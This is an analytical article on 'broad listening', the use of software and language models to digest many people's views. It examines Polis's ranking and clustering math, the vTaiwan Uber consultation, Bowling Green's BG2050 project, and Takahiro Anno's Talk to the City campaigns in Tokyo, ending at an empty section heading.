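# Broad listening: using AI to make sense of many people's views

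## What broad listening means and where the idea came from

Broad listening is the use of software to take in the views of very many people at once, by sorting, mapping or summarizing what they say. The name reverses "broadcasting." A radio station lets one person speak to millions, and social media can now let almost anyone do the same, but nothing comparable lets one person take in what millions say. Governments have long held surveys, hearings and calls for written comment, but these are all limited by the need for somebody to read the answers. Much of the recent interest in broad listening comes from the fact that language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, write and summarize it, can do a large part of that reading.

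Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and self-described civic hacker, made the idea widely known. In 2014 Tang worked on the technical side of the Sunflower Movement, whose members occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Tang entered the government in 2016, became the country's first digital minister, and is now its cyber ambassador at large. Tang is also a fellow at the University of Oxford (University of Oxford, 2025).

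### The cost of listening

The fullest argument for the idea is in *Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the 2024 book that Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl and others. They point out that speaking to many people has become much cheaper, while carefully digesting a range of views remains slow and expensive. To explain why, they quote the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." An official who spent one minute on each comment would need about four working weeks for ten thousand comments and more than eight working years for a million.

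Weyl and Tang argue that because attention is limited, any large conversation has to trade diversity against bandwidth, meaning how much gets across in the time available. People who differ in language, place and habits of talk need longer to understand one another, and may never reach a decision. A faster conversation tends to lose people who don't share its norms. Societies have mostly coped by picking a few people to speak for the rest, through election, appointment or sortition, which means drawing them by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Elections are rigid and costly, appointed panels have less legitimacy, and sortition leaves nearly everyone out of the conversation.

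The other way of coping has been to limit how much each person can say. People place orders to buy or sell in a market, and give a number of stars on a review site. In Exponential View's *Interview with Azeem Azhar* (2020), Tang similarly described voting as each person uploading three bits every four years.

A language model loosens this second restriction. Until recently a convener, the person or body that sets up a consultation, chooses its question and receives its result, could ask either closed or open questions. A computer can count the answers to closed questions, but they cover only the points the convener thought of. With open questions, staff had to read and sort every reply. Polis, the best-known tool in the field, offered something in between before language models were available for the job. People vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups the people by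 how they vote. With a language model, people can write freely and at length. The model splits their text into separate opinions, puts similar ones together and summarizes each group. *2024-06 Broad Listening* (2024), a log of posts kept by the Japanese engineer Hirokazu Nishio, includes an early case. Talk to the City, open-source software that works in this way, extracted 5,957 opinions from comments that 2,013 people had sent to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs about AI and copyright.

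Sorting hundreds of thousands of comments takes judgement, because careful readers can differ on whether "rents are too high" and "build more flats" are one opinion or two. Tang understates this in describing the work as merely tedious, with the same result whoever does it. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, of the organization Metagov, raise a further worry in an essay in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' 2025 collection, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They want people who deliberate together to encounter each other's actual words, without a language model smoothing them over.

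### Who coined the term

Weyl credits the idea to the work of Andrew Trask, a friend and doctoral student, though people often credit Tang with the phrase because Tang made it famous. Weyl made the attribution in a message to Nishio and to Takahiro Anno, the engineer and novelist who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with broad listening as his method. Nishio's *Naming Broad Listening* reproduces the message and the exchange that followed, in which Nishio congratulated Trask on inventing the term, and Trask thanked them both and did not dispute it.

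This evidence is thin, since it consists of a friend's word and a gracious reply, and neither dates the coinage. But it fits with Tang having described much the same thing under other names for years. In a December 2016 radio interview with Keith Menconi (archive.tw, 2016), Tang observed that radio lets millions of people listen to one or two, who have no way to listen to the millions. Tang called the remedy "scalable listening technologies". By October 2020 Tang was calling it "listening at scale", and told Azhar that the Sunflower Movement had opened people's imagination to it. The same phrase appears in Conversations with Tyler's *Audrey Tang on the Technology of Democracy*. So Tang was drawing the contrast with radio by 2016 at the latest, whether or not Trask was working on the idea then. In the message, Weyl credits Trask with both the idea and the name, but the credit for the name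 is better supported.

Trask's own version is also a rather different project. He directs OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and he explained his thinking at length on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, whose host had recently joined OpenMined's board. In his telling, the history of information technology is a history of increasing scale. Someone who shouts in a crowded place can reach perhaps a hundred people, and today one person can very nearly reach everyone on Earth, so the work of broadcasting is almost finished. Listening has lagged far behind. Trask names the methods people have used so far:

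- **Literary canon.** Ten witnesses each write an account, someone reads the ten and writes a new one, and so on upward. The nuance survives, but it may take a decade or a century before one text draws on ten thousand people.
- **Sampling.** One interview or case stands in for the whole group. This is quick, and easy for an advertiser to abuse.
- **Statistics.** Numbers cover everyone, at the price of nearly everything that made the answers different.

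According to Trask, three obstacles prevent anything better. The first is information overload, which Simon described. The second is privacy, because people often won't publish the most useful things they know, such as details about their health. The third is veracity, because readers often can't tell an honest account from a fake or paid one. A patient who wants to hear from everyone who has taken a certain drug faces all three, and typically finds a trial summary and a few doubtful reviews.

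Trask argues that individuals cannot overcome these obstacles alone, so they leave the job to central authorities, which then decide what everyone gets to hear. He therefore sees broad listening as a question about the concentration of power. In the system he proposes, people would keep their data on machines they control, encryption would allow calculations on the data without exposing it, and each person would decide whose predictions their data may improve. Tang's consultations don't need such a system because participants volunteer opinions they are willing to have others read.

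OpenMined's *What is Broad Listening?* uses smoking to illustrate the promise of broad listening. OpenMined argues that a consumer in the 1960s who could have heard from millions of smokers and non-smokers would have seen the danger at once, and that perhaps no disinformation campaign could have survived. The example is weaker than it looks because the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. For much of that period the evidence was already public, and the difficulty was getting people to believe it and act on it.

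### One listener or many

Tang switches freely between two senses of the phrase. In the many-to-one sense, an official or a candidate hears the public. Tang told CommonWealth Magazine, a Taiwanese publication, in March 2026 that in broad listening "one person listens to millions of people" and reflects back what they share and where they differ. Tang also uses this sense when calling the state "a broad listening device, not a broadcasting device". Trask's version is many-to-one too, but his listener can be anybody, including a shopper, a patient or a senator. The other sense is many-to-many, where members of the public hear each other. In a July 2025 interview about Japan's upper house election, also held by archive.tw, Tang said that broad listening "enables millions of people to listen to one another", as if only a few of them were talking. Both senses already appeared in the 2016 interview.

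Many-to-one listening can end in a private memo. A candidate who rewrites a manifesto after studying ten thousand comments has listened, even if none of the commenters ever learns what the others think. A government with no interest in democracy might also want this kind of listening. Many-to-many listening needs a public result that ordinary participants can read. It succeeds if they understand their opponents better than before, and evidence that a policy changed is not enough to show that they do.

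Tang's model for the many-to-many sense is the Sunflower occupation, which used no AI. More than twenty civic groups each took one aspect of the trade agreement, such as labor rights or telecom security, and discussed it in and around the parliament. Volunteers filmed the debates, stenographers typed them into shared documents, and the next day's crowd took up the points left undecided. By Tang's account, up to half a million people took part on a single day. The participants ended with a set of demands that people could live with, even if not everyone fully agreed, and the speaker of the parliament accepted them.

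In the collection by Barry and colleagues, Tang, Deb Roy of MIT and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguish more clearly between listening, bridging and deliberation. In listening, leaders hear a wide range of people. Bridging brings divided groups together, and in deliberation people reason toward a decision. By these definitions, much of what Tang calls broad listening is bridging.

### Tang's case against the feed

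Tang emphasizes the many-to-many sense when talking about social media. In the July 2025 interview, Tang said that YouTube is still a broadcasting technology, but one that turns everybody into a broadcaster and favors those who hold attention by making people angry. Tang calls this "engagement through enragement" and has proposed a mock unit for it, polarization per minute. In Tang's account, everyone posts, reposts and mocks, and hardly anyone has the time or space to listen. Tang would instead have a statement rise in the ranking when people in opposing groups support it, regardless of its total support. This is also called bridging, in a narrower, technical sense of the word.

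Tang makes the role of feeds in polarization sound more certain than it is. In *Plurality*, Tang and Weyl acknowledge "mixed findings" on whether recommendation algorithms make polarization worse. But the case for better listening tools doesn't depend on this claim, because a feed could give its readers a poor idea of what most people think without affecting polarization.

When an interviewer suggested in July 2025 that broad listening had seen only a few applications, Tang answered that millions of people use it every day, and gave Community Notes as the example. On the platform X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The software places the raters on a single line of opinion, which in much of the West runs roughly from left to right. It then estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters whose views it suits, and publishes the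 notes that still rate well after it discounts that support.

That is bridging on a very large scale, but calling it listening stretches the idea a long way. Nobody has asked the public a question or receives a picture of what the public thinks. A reader sees one note under one post. OpenMined at least grades its examples, counting Yelp reviews and Instagram comments as "weak" forms of broad listening and Polis and Talk to the City as strong ones. If Community Notes counts without any such grading, broad listening looks far better established than the record of actual consultations suggests. Tang conceded in the same interview that Community Notes has limits even as a corrective, since notes during the Japanese election appeared about six hours after the conspiracy theories had begun to trend.

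### A promise to answer

Software that reduces the work of reading comments also makes it easier to hold a consultation for show. In the collection by Barry and colleagues, Micah Sifry, who writes on civic technology, examines two of the Obama administration's online participation projects. He warns that without backing from those in power, such platforms can attract many people but give them no real influence.

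Tang's answer is that the convener must agree beforehand to be "a committed listening partner" who responds point by point to the results that a language model has summarized. Tang has said that this is all that broad listening needs. In Tang's example of Bowling Green, Kentucky, local developers, museum curators and others promised such a response if residents could agree on a future for the city in 2050. They also promised to act on what Tang calls the uncommon ground, the positions that otherwise divided groups share. Taiwan has a similar standing rule for petitions. Any petition with more than 5,000 signatures must get an official response, whatever the age of the person who started it, Tang explained in *Conversation with Ezra Klein*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang wanted such input to receive at least as much attention as ministers give to questions in parliament.

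Promising to answer people's views is a much weaker commitment than promising to do what they ask. Tang told Exponential View that these consultations set the agenda but do not write the law, and that they look for what people can live with, which is less demanding than full agreement. An official can promise to answer without giving up the power to decide, and can keep that promise while rejecting every point. If the official explains the refusals publicly, though, people can at least dispute the reasons.

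The process also needs more than a promise to answer participants. Tang's second lesson from Taiwan, as told to Klein, was that trolls and bots must have no effect on the outcome, which is Trask's problem of veracity again. Taiwan relies on its phone companies to solve it. Participants confirm a mobile number, and buying a SIM card there requires two photo IDs. A country that sells SIM cards without checking ID would need some other way to make sure that each participant is a different, real person.

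## How Polis turns votes on short statements into a map of opinion

Polis, which dates from 2012, groups people by how they vote on one another's short statements. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describe the method in detail in *Polis* (2021). The code is open source, so outsiders can check how Polis behaves in practice.

### A conversation from the first card to the last

The convener writes a short description of the topic and some seed statements, so that the first people to arrive have something to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) uses the example of a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. A participant sees one statement at a time, such as "Dogs are more loyal", and presses agree, disagree or pass. Some statements are about the voter ("I currently own a cat"), which later helps the convener interpret the results.

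Anyone who thinks a view is missing can add a statement of up to 140 characters. Under strict moderation, others see it only after the convener approves it. Under permissive moderation, others see it immediately, and the convener can remove it later. Either way, Polis doesn't tell the author what the convener decided. It also records the author as agreeing with the statement, and Gelauff estimates that this record is probably wrong for nearly a fifth of the statements with enough data to check.

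Participants cannot reply to one another, and a notice on the screen reminds them of this (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*). Small and colleagues left out reply threads to make it harder for one person to drag everyone off topic. An insult that could attract fifty angry answers and take over a forum thread gets some disagree votes on Polis, and then the next statement appears. The mathematics also depends on this rule, because everyone who votes on a statement has to be voting on the same thing, and a reply such as "No, that's wrong" means nothing without the remark it answers.

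Polis participants can't ask what someone meant or answer an objection. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng argue that exchanges like these, where people clarify and change their positions, are essential to deliberation. A participant who half agrees with a statement can only vote on it or write a better one. So Polis is good at finding existing agreement, but much less suited to helping people reason their way to a new position.

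### Which statement comes next

A busy conversation soon has more statements than anyone will vote on, so the software has to choose. It draws the next card at random, but with some statements weighted more heavily than others. For a statement with A agrees and P passes out of S votes, the weight, or priority, is:

- a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)
- p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)
- importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a
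- priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the estimated shares of agrees and passes, and the added 1 and 2 make both start at one half. E, for extremity, measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map described below. The last bracket is a bonus for new statements that starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and approaches 1 with more votes.

For example, two statements might each have ten votes and an extremity of 1. The first has 8 agrees, 1 disagree and 1 pass, so a is 0.75, p is about 0.17 and importance is 1.25. Multiplying the importance by 3 and squaring the result gives a priority of about 14.1. The second has 1 agree, 8 disagrees and 1 pass, which gives a priority of about 0.69. The first is about 20 times as likely to come up next, even though both are equally good at telling people apart.

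Early passes lower a statement's priority even more. By the same formula, a statement with no votes and an extremity of zero has a priority of about 5.1. If its first three votes are all passes, its priority falls to about 0.06. Gelauff warns that other participants may then rarely see it.

In the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analyzed, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Some of that may be because the software tends to show people statements that others have already agreed with. The effect should be measurable, since every statement had an equal chance of being shown until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Gelauff proposes using the bug as a natural experiment. The bug may have affected the last days of the Bowling Green consultation described below, which closed on March 17, 2025.

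### From votes to groups

The software stores the votes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree −1 and a pass 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so the software fills each gap with that statement's average vote. It generally leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

With a hundred statements, each participant is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in that space along which people differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Polis uses only these two directions as the axes of its map, where people who vote alike end up close together. The axes have no names, so somebody has to read the statements to work out what each axis means.

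The averages used to fill in missing votes pull people with few votes toward the middle, so the software moves them back out. It multiplies each person's distance from the center by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center as before.

A method called k-means then divides the map into opinion groups. It places a given number of centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. To save computing time, Polis first sorts people into about a hundred small clusters and then groups those. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and picks the one whose groups are tightest and farthest apart. The display changes only after a new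 number has come out best four times in a row.

The map leaves out much of the variation in how people vote. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, the first direction captured 22% of that variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. The method also always divides participants into at least two groups, so a public that mostly agrees will still appear as two camps. Moats and Tseng note that the Uber participants looked less like two clusters than like one long spectrum that the software had cut in two.

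### Scoring agreement across groups

The convener's report lists the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else. It can also rank statements by what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus, which is bridging in the technical sense. For each group, the software calculates (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), and it multiplies the results together. Suppose a conversation has one group of 90 people and another of 10, and everybody votes on two statements:

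| | Agrees in group of 90 | Agrees in group of 10 | Total agrees | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 88 | 1 | 89 | 0.16 |
| Second statement | 60 | 7 | 67 | 0.44 |

The first statement has the larger majority, but the second ranks far higher because most people in both groups support it. This scoring protects a minority from being outvoted on every point, but it also gives each member of a small group a lot of power. One more agree vote from the group of ten would raise the first statement's score by half, while one more from the group of ninety would barely change it. The scores therefore depend heavily on where k-means happened to draw the line between groups. They also fall as the number of groups rises. With 80% support in every group, a statement scores about 0.64 if there are two large groups and 0.41 if there are four.

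Polis also lists the statements with the most support, but this list has the opposite weakness. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) notes that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the first set will appear on the list. The paper studies the problem using computational social choice, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences, and acknowledges that Polis tries to fix it with separate lists for each group.

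Some evidence suggests that other methods do better. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared Polis's summary with two alternatives in a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample. One alternative, from social choice theory, aimed to include every perspective, and the other, from argumentation theory, aimed to keep the statements within each perspective consistent. People consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than the Polis one. The trial measured whether people felt represented, which matters a good deal for whether they accept a result, but an official might still learn more from a different summary.

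### What the software and the convener decide

The 119 conversations Gelauff studied, all with public data, are the best evidence on how Polis works in practice, though they are not a random sample and one Slovak organization ran 22 of them. The median conversation was small, with 332 participants, 128 statements and 32.5 votes per person, and voting lasted about eleven days.

Polis reported two groups in about 75% of the conversations. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes and got the same answer in only 70 of 112 cases. The new calculation found more groups in 33 of the others and fewer in 9. The numbers differ because Polis updates its map continuously, starting each time from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. The recalculated numbers aren't necessarily better. But reports and news stories often lead with the number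 of groups, and in more than a third of these conversations that number depended on the sequence of updates.

The convener's choices matter at least as much. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where conveners let few new ones through, but on only 15% in open-ended conversations. People spent the same time on both, a little under four minutes in a first visit, and cast slightly more votes when there were fewer statements (33 versus 27). A convener who accepts every statement gets a wider range of views, but each participant sees a much smaller share of them.

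Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements, about 18% of the final set. They don't seem to have chosen only safe ones, since 29% of the votes on seeds were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' own statements. They also rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was lower. The rejected statements that already had at least ten votes stood out mainly because many people passed on them, and hardly differed in how many disagreed. This suggests that conveners were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than censoring unpopular views. Statements that conveners rejected before anyone could vote can't be checked this way.

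### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

Polis owes much of its reputation to vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers from the Taiwanese civic hacking community g0v built with the government after the Sunflower Movement. The paper *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues, describes the process as a way for citizens and officials to reach rough consensus on national issues, online and in person. Its case study is a July 2015 consultation on whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies.

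The organizers invited taxi and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a mix of regions and genders. By Moats and Tseng's count, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. Moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the final analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people.

The software found one group in favor of Uber and one against. Both wanted safety, fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers, and liked the idea of the government using the challenge from Uber to improve taxis. Wording made a large difference. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi service could be better. Small and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this.

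Tang describes the consultation as a gradual reconciliation. In a July 2025 interview, Tang said that thousands of different views came down to four positions, that bridges between them reduced the four to two, and that the bridge between those two became the uncommon ground, which then passed into policy. Tang also wrote in a 2016 post on the consultation that four groups quickly merged into two. Nishio excerpts the post in translation in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

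The number of groups did fall from four to two, but there is little sign that opponents moved toward each other. Moats and Tseng obtained day-by-day data, for which a Polis data scientist had recalculated the groups. The month-long consultation had four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third. On the first day, people had only about twenty statements to vote on. The number probably fell because the clustering stabilized as votes came in.

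The moderator also influenced the result more than the usual account suggests. One of the moderator's seed statements said that Uber drivers should have insurance, although Small and colleagues cite the agreement on liability insurance as an example of consensus that emerged by itself. When someone wrote that Uber was an IT business, the moderator soon added the opposite view. The moderator deleted several long statements accusing the government of failing to enforce the law, and probably wrote the shorter replacement, which said that the government should simply suspend Uber and that citizens needn't give their opinions. That replacement got more disagree votes than any other statement. Moats and Tseng conclude that the debate was less polarized than the split into two groups suggests, although their diagrams count only agree votes and, as they acknowledge, may understate the division.

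The consultation affected the law. The transport ministry revised several rules. Shareable reported that taxis would no longer have to be yellow and that "high-end" app-based services could operate if they didn't undercut existing prices. The dispute with Uber continued, and fines for its drivers rose.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025

Polis uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any changes. For the same reason, it cannot show a convener that three hundred statements are about entertainment. Someone has to interpret the statements separately, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate that doing this in depth for one such consultation takes dozens of hours. In Bowling Green, a language model did this work.

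The city had already used Polis in 2018, with about 2,000 participants, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. In February 2025 the government of surrounding Warren County, working with a local consultancy and Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, opened a much larger consultation called What Could BG Be? The county expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. According to Apolitical, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could say what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years.

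The official results, *We Asked. You answered*, list 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. The average participant cast about 131 votes, four times the figure for the median conversation in Gelauff's study, but voted on only about 3% of the roughly 3,940 ideas in the final set. A week before the end, moderators had cut about 5,500 submissions to nearly 3,500, mainly because of repetition, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*. The organizers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the participants resembled the county's residents.

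Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote summaries. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* claims insights "in minutes rather than months," but the published report advises readers to verify the conclusions before using them to make decisions. The report's short summaries are rather bland. The one on housing, for example, mentions calls for more variety and affordability but not where people disagreed.

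Planners later described the disagreements in *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), written in preparation for the county's next comprehensive plan. It uses a "Consensus Index" based on how evenly support is spread across groups of voters, which is much the same idea as bridging. Residents broadly wanted more sidewalks, protected farmland, and sewers and drainage in place before new building. They were more divided over rent regulation, nuclear energy and fluoride, and tended to dislike branding the city an "AI capital." The county's elected head, Doug Gorman, told Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive.

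Eight groups of volunteers then studied the results alongside their own proposals. Their recommendations, due in late 2025, reached the county's governing body on April 30, 2026, as Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). One of the plan's nine priorities includes riverfront development, a larger convention center and a place on the Bourbon Trail. The plan contains no point-by-point response to the public's ideas, though Tang had said local leaders would give one. Without that response or the votes behind each proposal, residents cannot easily tell which parts of the plan came from them. Traffic on Scottsville Road was among the subjects people raised most, but the plan doesn't mention the road, and its transport proposals are mostly about shuttles, greenways and other alternatives to driving. The comprehensive plan, due in the 2027 planning cycle, may still address the traffic, since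 *Community Sentiment Analysis* lists congestion there among residents' most immediate concerns.

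## Talk to the City and Takahiro Anno's campaign in Tokyo

Talk to the City works without voting, unlike the Bowling Green project, in which a language model sorted ideas that residents had already voted on. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), the software suits discussions in which nobody yet knows which topics matter most and the organizer wants to avoid narrow questions. It accepts survey answers, interviews, blog posts, tweets and the results of Polis conversations.

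### From a table of comments to a map

The version that Anno's team used starts from a two-column table of comment IDs and text. Nishio, who worked on the campaign, explains that a single script runs all the later steps.

First, a language model splits each comment into separate opinions. Suppose an illustrator writes, "Nobody asked me before training on my drawings, and companies should at least label AI pictures." The model might extract two opinions, that AI companies should ask artists for permission and that companies should label AI pictures. The first involves some interpretation, since the illustrator complained about not being asked but didn't propose a rule.

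The software then turns each opinion into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings have similar lists. A package called BERTopic groups the vectors using two methods, UMAP and HDBSCAN (Nishio, *Talk to the City*). UMAP reduces the long lists to a few dimensions while trying to keep similar opinions close together. HDBSCAN then finds clusters of points, whether tightly or loosely packed. Finally, a language model writes a label and a short summary for each cluster, and the script produces a web page that shows every opinion as a dot on a map.

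Nishio's test of the software on Japan's AI and copyright comments, mentioned earlier, shows the scale at which it can work. The Agency for Cultural Affairs received 24,938 comments on its draft, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025). The map in Nishio's *TTTC* (2024) draws on 2,013 people, with about three opinions from each. If each person commented once, the map covers about 8% of the comments. A colleague at the AI Objectives Institute later made a second report from the comments, in which readers can open a cluster to see smaller ones inside. Nishio made the first map at the end of May, after the agency had published its own report on March 15, 2024, so the map could not have influenced the agency's report.

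Each dot on a Talk to the City map is an opinion rather than a person, as it would be on a Polis map, so a large cluster means only that people raised the subject often. Someone who makes five points gets five dots, while someone who agrees with all five but writes nothing gets none. Opposite opinions can also land side by side, because "artists should have to give permission" and "artists shouldn't have to give permission" are about the same thing.

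So the map helps find out what people care about, but it can't replace a vote or a survey. The AI Objectives Institute says it did not design the software for identity-checked voting, and it assumes that conveners can survey a reasonably representative sample. A convener could use Talk to the City to find the issues and Polis to test support for them. During the campaign, Nishio ran a Polis conversation using the six main candidates' answers to a newspaper's question about what qualities a governor needs.

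### A manifesto that voters could edit

Anno announced his candidacy in June 2024. He said in a statement that candidates normally use the election period to broadcast their views, but he wanted to use it to hear people's opinions. *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (2024) reproduces the statement in a machine translation that wrongly renders his name as "Yasuno".

Anno published his manifesto as slides and on GitHub, a site where programmers propose, discuss and accept changes to shared files. According to Plurality, voters could respond there, on X, through online forms or by calling a phone line answered by an AI system. The team used Talk to the City to map opinions, starting with a June 12 report on reactions to Anno's candidacy and a June 15 report on issues before the metropolitan assembly. Anno then revised the manifesto, and the campaign repeated the process.

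An AI avatar of Anno explained his manifesto on YouTube. It answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. An avatar that explains a candidate's policies is mostly broadcasting. It becomes a way of listening when somebody studies the questions and changes something as a result. The team did use human input to improve the avatar's answers, as one of the posts in Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* (2024) explains, but improving the answers doesn't necessarily improve the policies.

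Anno accepted 87 proposed changes to the manifesto, some of them technical corrections. When Schneier and Sanders asked him for a meaningful example, he chose a GitHub user's proposal to use public money to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to babies. The change appeared in the manifesto after one day. Schneier and Sanders write that it became national policy nineteen months later, which doesn't fit their publication date of January 2026. They also give no evidence that the campaign influenced the policy.

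The example does show how easily a participant could trace a suggestion. Unlike the residents of Bowling Green, the GitHub user could point to the exact edit.

The format also favored certain kinds of suggestion. Nishio's *Discussion of methodology vs. value equation* reproduces a post by Masatoshi Adachi, who says he promoted similar projects in Japan early on. Adachi argued that GitHub suits debates about methods better than debates about values. That seems right, since one edit can add a vaccine to a list but can't settle whether Tokyo should spend more on the old or the young.

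In a conversation with Anno that September, which appears in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio also pointed out that people who had looked at the map of dots had nowhere to meet and discuss it. They could post on X with the campaign's hashtag and hope that someone noticed. The campaign was much better at many-to-one listening than at helping voters hear each other.

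### What 154,638 votes can and cannot show

Anno, who had no party and almost no money, came fifth out of 56 candidates, with 154,638 votes, or 2.3%. The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, won with 2,918,015, and the fourth-placed candidate had 267,699, according to the Tokyo election commission's official count, *東京都知事選挙 候補者別得票数（全候補）* (2024). According to Nishio's digest, Anno's total was the highest ever for a candidate in their thirties.

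But it doesn't show that voters supported broad listening. They could have liked Anno's policies, his background as an engineer and novelist, or the novelty of the avatar, without caring whether he had accepted anyone's edits. The political climate also favored independents. The historian Junichi Hasegawa argues in *2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* that their appeal fits with public skepticism about party politics. Nishio himself suggested during the campaign that people interested only in IT, who had perhaps never voted before, finally had a candidate they could support.

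The official count shows that Anno's support was uneven across Tokyo. About 80% of his votes came from the 23 central wards, compared with 67% of Koike's. He received 12 votes for every 100 of hers in Chiyoda, the ward that contains the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but fewer than three in Adachi, on the northern edge. These figures don't explain why people voted for him, and there was no comparable campaign without the listening to show what difference it made.

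As further evidence, Tang has said that an independent ranking put Anno's platform first for usefulness, ahead of Koike's. An Asahi Shimbun report quoted in Nishio's *Diary 2024-07-01* confirms that Anno came first. Waseda University's manifesto institute gave him 50 points and Koike, in second place, 34. The institute praised his analysis of current conditions and his participatory approach.

However, Nishio points out in the same entry that one of the institute's criteria was how much of a manifesto came from citizens, so the ranking didn't quite measure "usefulness". A manifesto that voters could edit was bound to do well on that criterion, so the ranking isn't independent proof that public input made the policies better. The scores would be more informative without that criterion.

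### From city hall to parliament

Koike's government adopted broad listening within months of her election victory over Anno, its best-known user. In a policy speech to the metropolitan assembly, quoted in Nishio's *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング* (2024), she said she wanted to use it in many areas of the city's work. The city would test it on a long-term strategy for the 2050s, with Anno as an adviser.

The Tokyo government asked people what they wanted the city to be like in the 2050s, and took answers by online form, email, post and X. It had received 11,388 ideas by December 12, 2024, and extended the deadline by popular demand, according to its press conference slides, *未来の東京へのアイデア 募集状況* (2024). A child under ten wanted shoes that float in the air, a man in his fifties wanted Japanese companies to return to their golden age, and a woman in her seventies imagined her grandchildren raising children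 of their own.

An interim report covered 12,102 opinions extracted from 11,622 submissions, barely more than one each. Most were short wishes, unlike the denser arguments about copyright. Respondents weren't asked to choose between wishes or say what they would give up for them. Koike promised that the strategy would reflect a wide range of voices, but with more than ten thousand wishes to draw on, she could say that of almost any strategy.

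Anno founded Digital Democracy 2030, a project to build free, politically neutral software for democracy. Its successor to Talk to the City, Kouchou AI, follows the same basic steps and is meant for local governments and others in Japan. *Kōchō* is the ordinary administrative word for hearing the public, and its two characters mean "broad" and "listen."

Anno also founded a party, Team Mirai ("Future"). In the upper house election of July 2025, it received more than 1.5 million votes nationally and Anno won a seat. The party won 11 seats in the lower house election of February 2026. It can attract voters, but as in 2024, the results don't show that its way of making policy is the reason.

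The party's 2025 manifesto better shows whether the listening mattered. A chatbot called Idobata let people suggest changes in conversation and filed the proposals on GitHub for them. Schneier and Sanders report about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, of which 190 came from the chatbot. That is about 2% of the chatbot's suggestions, compared with 158 of the roughly 200 that arrived in other ways, presumably straight through GitHub. Some of those 158 may have been the team's own corrections. Still, the chatbot let many more people make suggestions, but the party accepted theirs far less often than those from people who knew how to use GitHub.

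Counting accepted changes doesn't show how important they were. Someone outside the party would need to compare the versions and see whether any main promise changed. This should be possible for 2024, because the team published a list of every change between versions 1.0 and 2.0. So far, the evidence indicates only that public suggestions changed many details and at least one real policy, and that Anno kept the final say over all of them.

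The party has since tried to learn more from each person by using an AI interviewer that asks about a topic and follows up on the answers. By December 7, 2025, it had held more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics. In one forty-minute session about a bill to shrink the parliament, the interviewer kept returning to details such as which kinds of seats to cut. The respondent eventually objected that the point was for parliament to show it could reform itself. A survey with fixed answers would probably have recorded this person as a supporter of the bill and missed the reason. Schneier and Sanders don't report whether any of the interviews changed the party's position.

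After visiting Taiwan, Anno's team concluded that use of Join, the government's participation platform, had shrunk since Tang left office. Anno now wants tools that can run without a charismatic leader or human facilitators. He also thinks people will tire of taking part unless they see action follow. These two aims conflict somewhat, because software can collect and sort opinions automatically but a politician still has to act on them.

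### What the summaries lose

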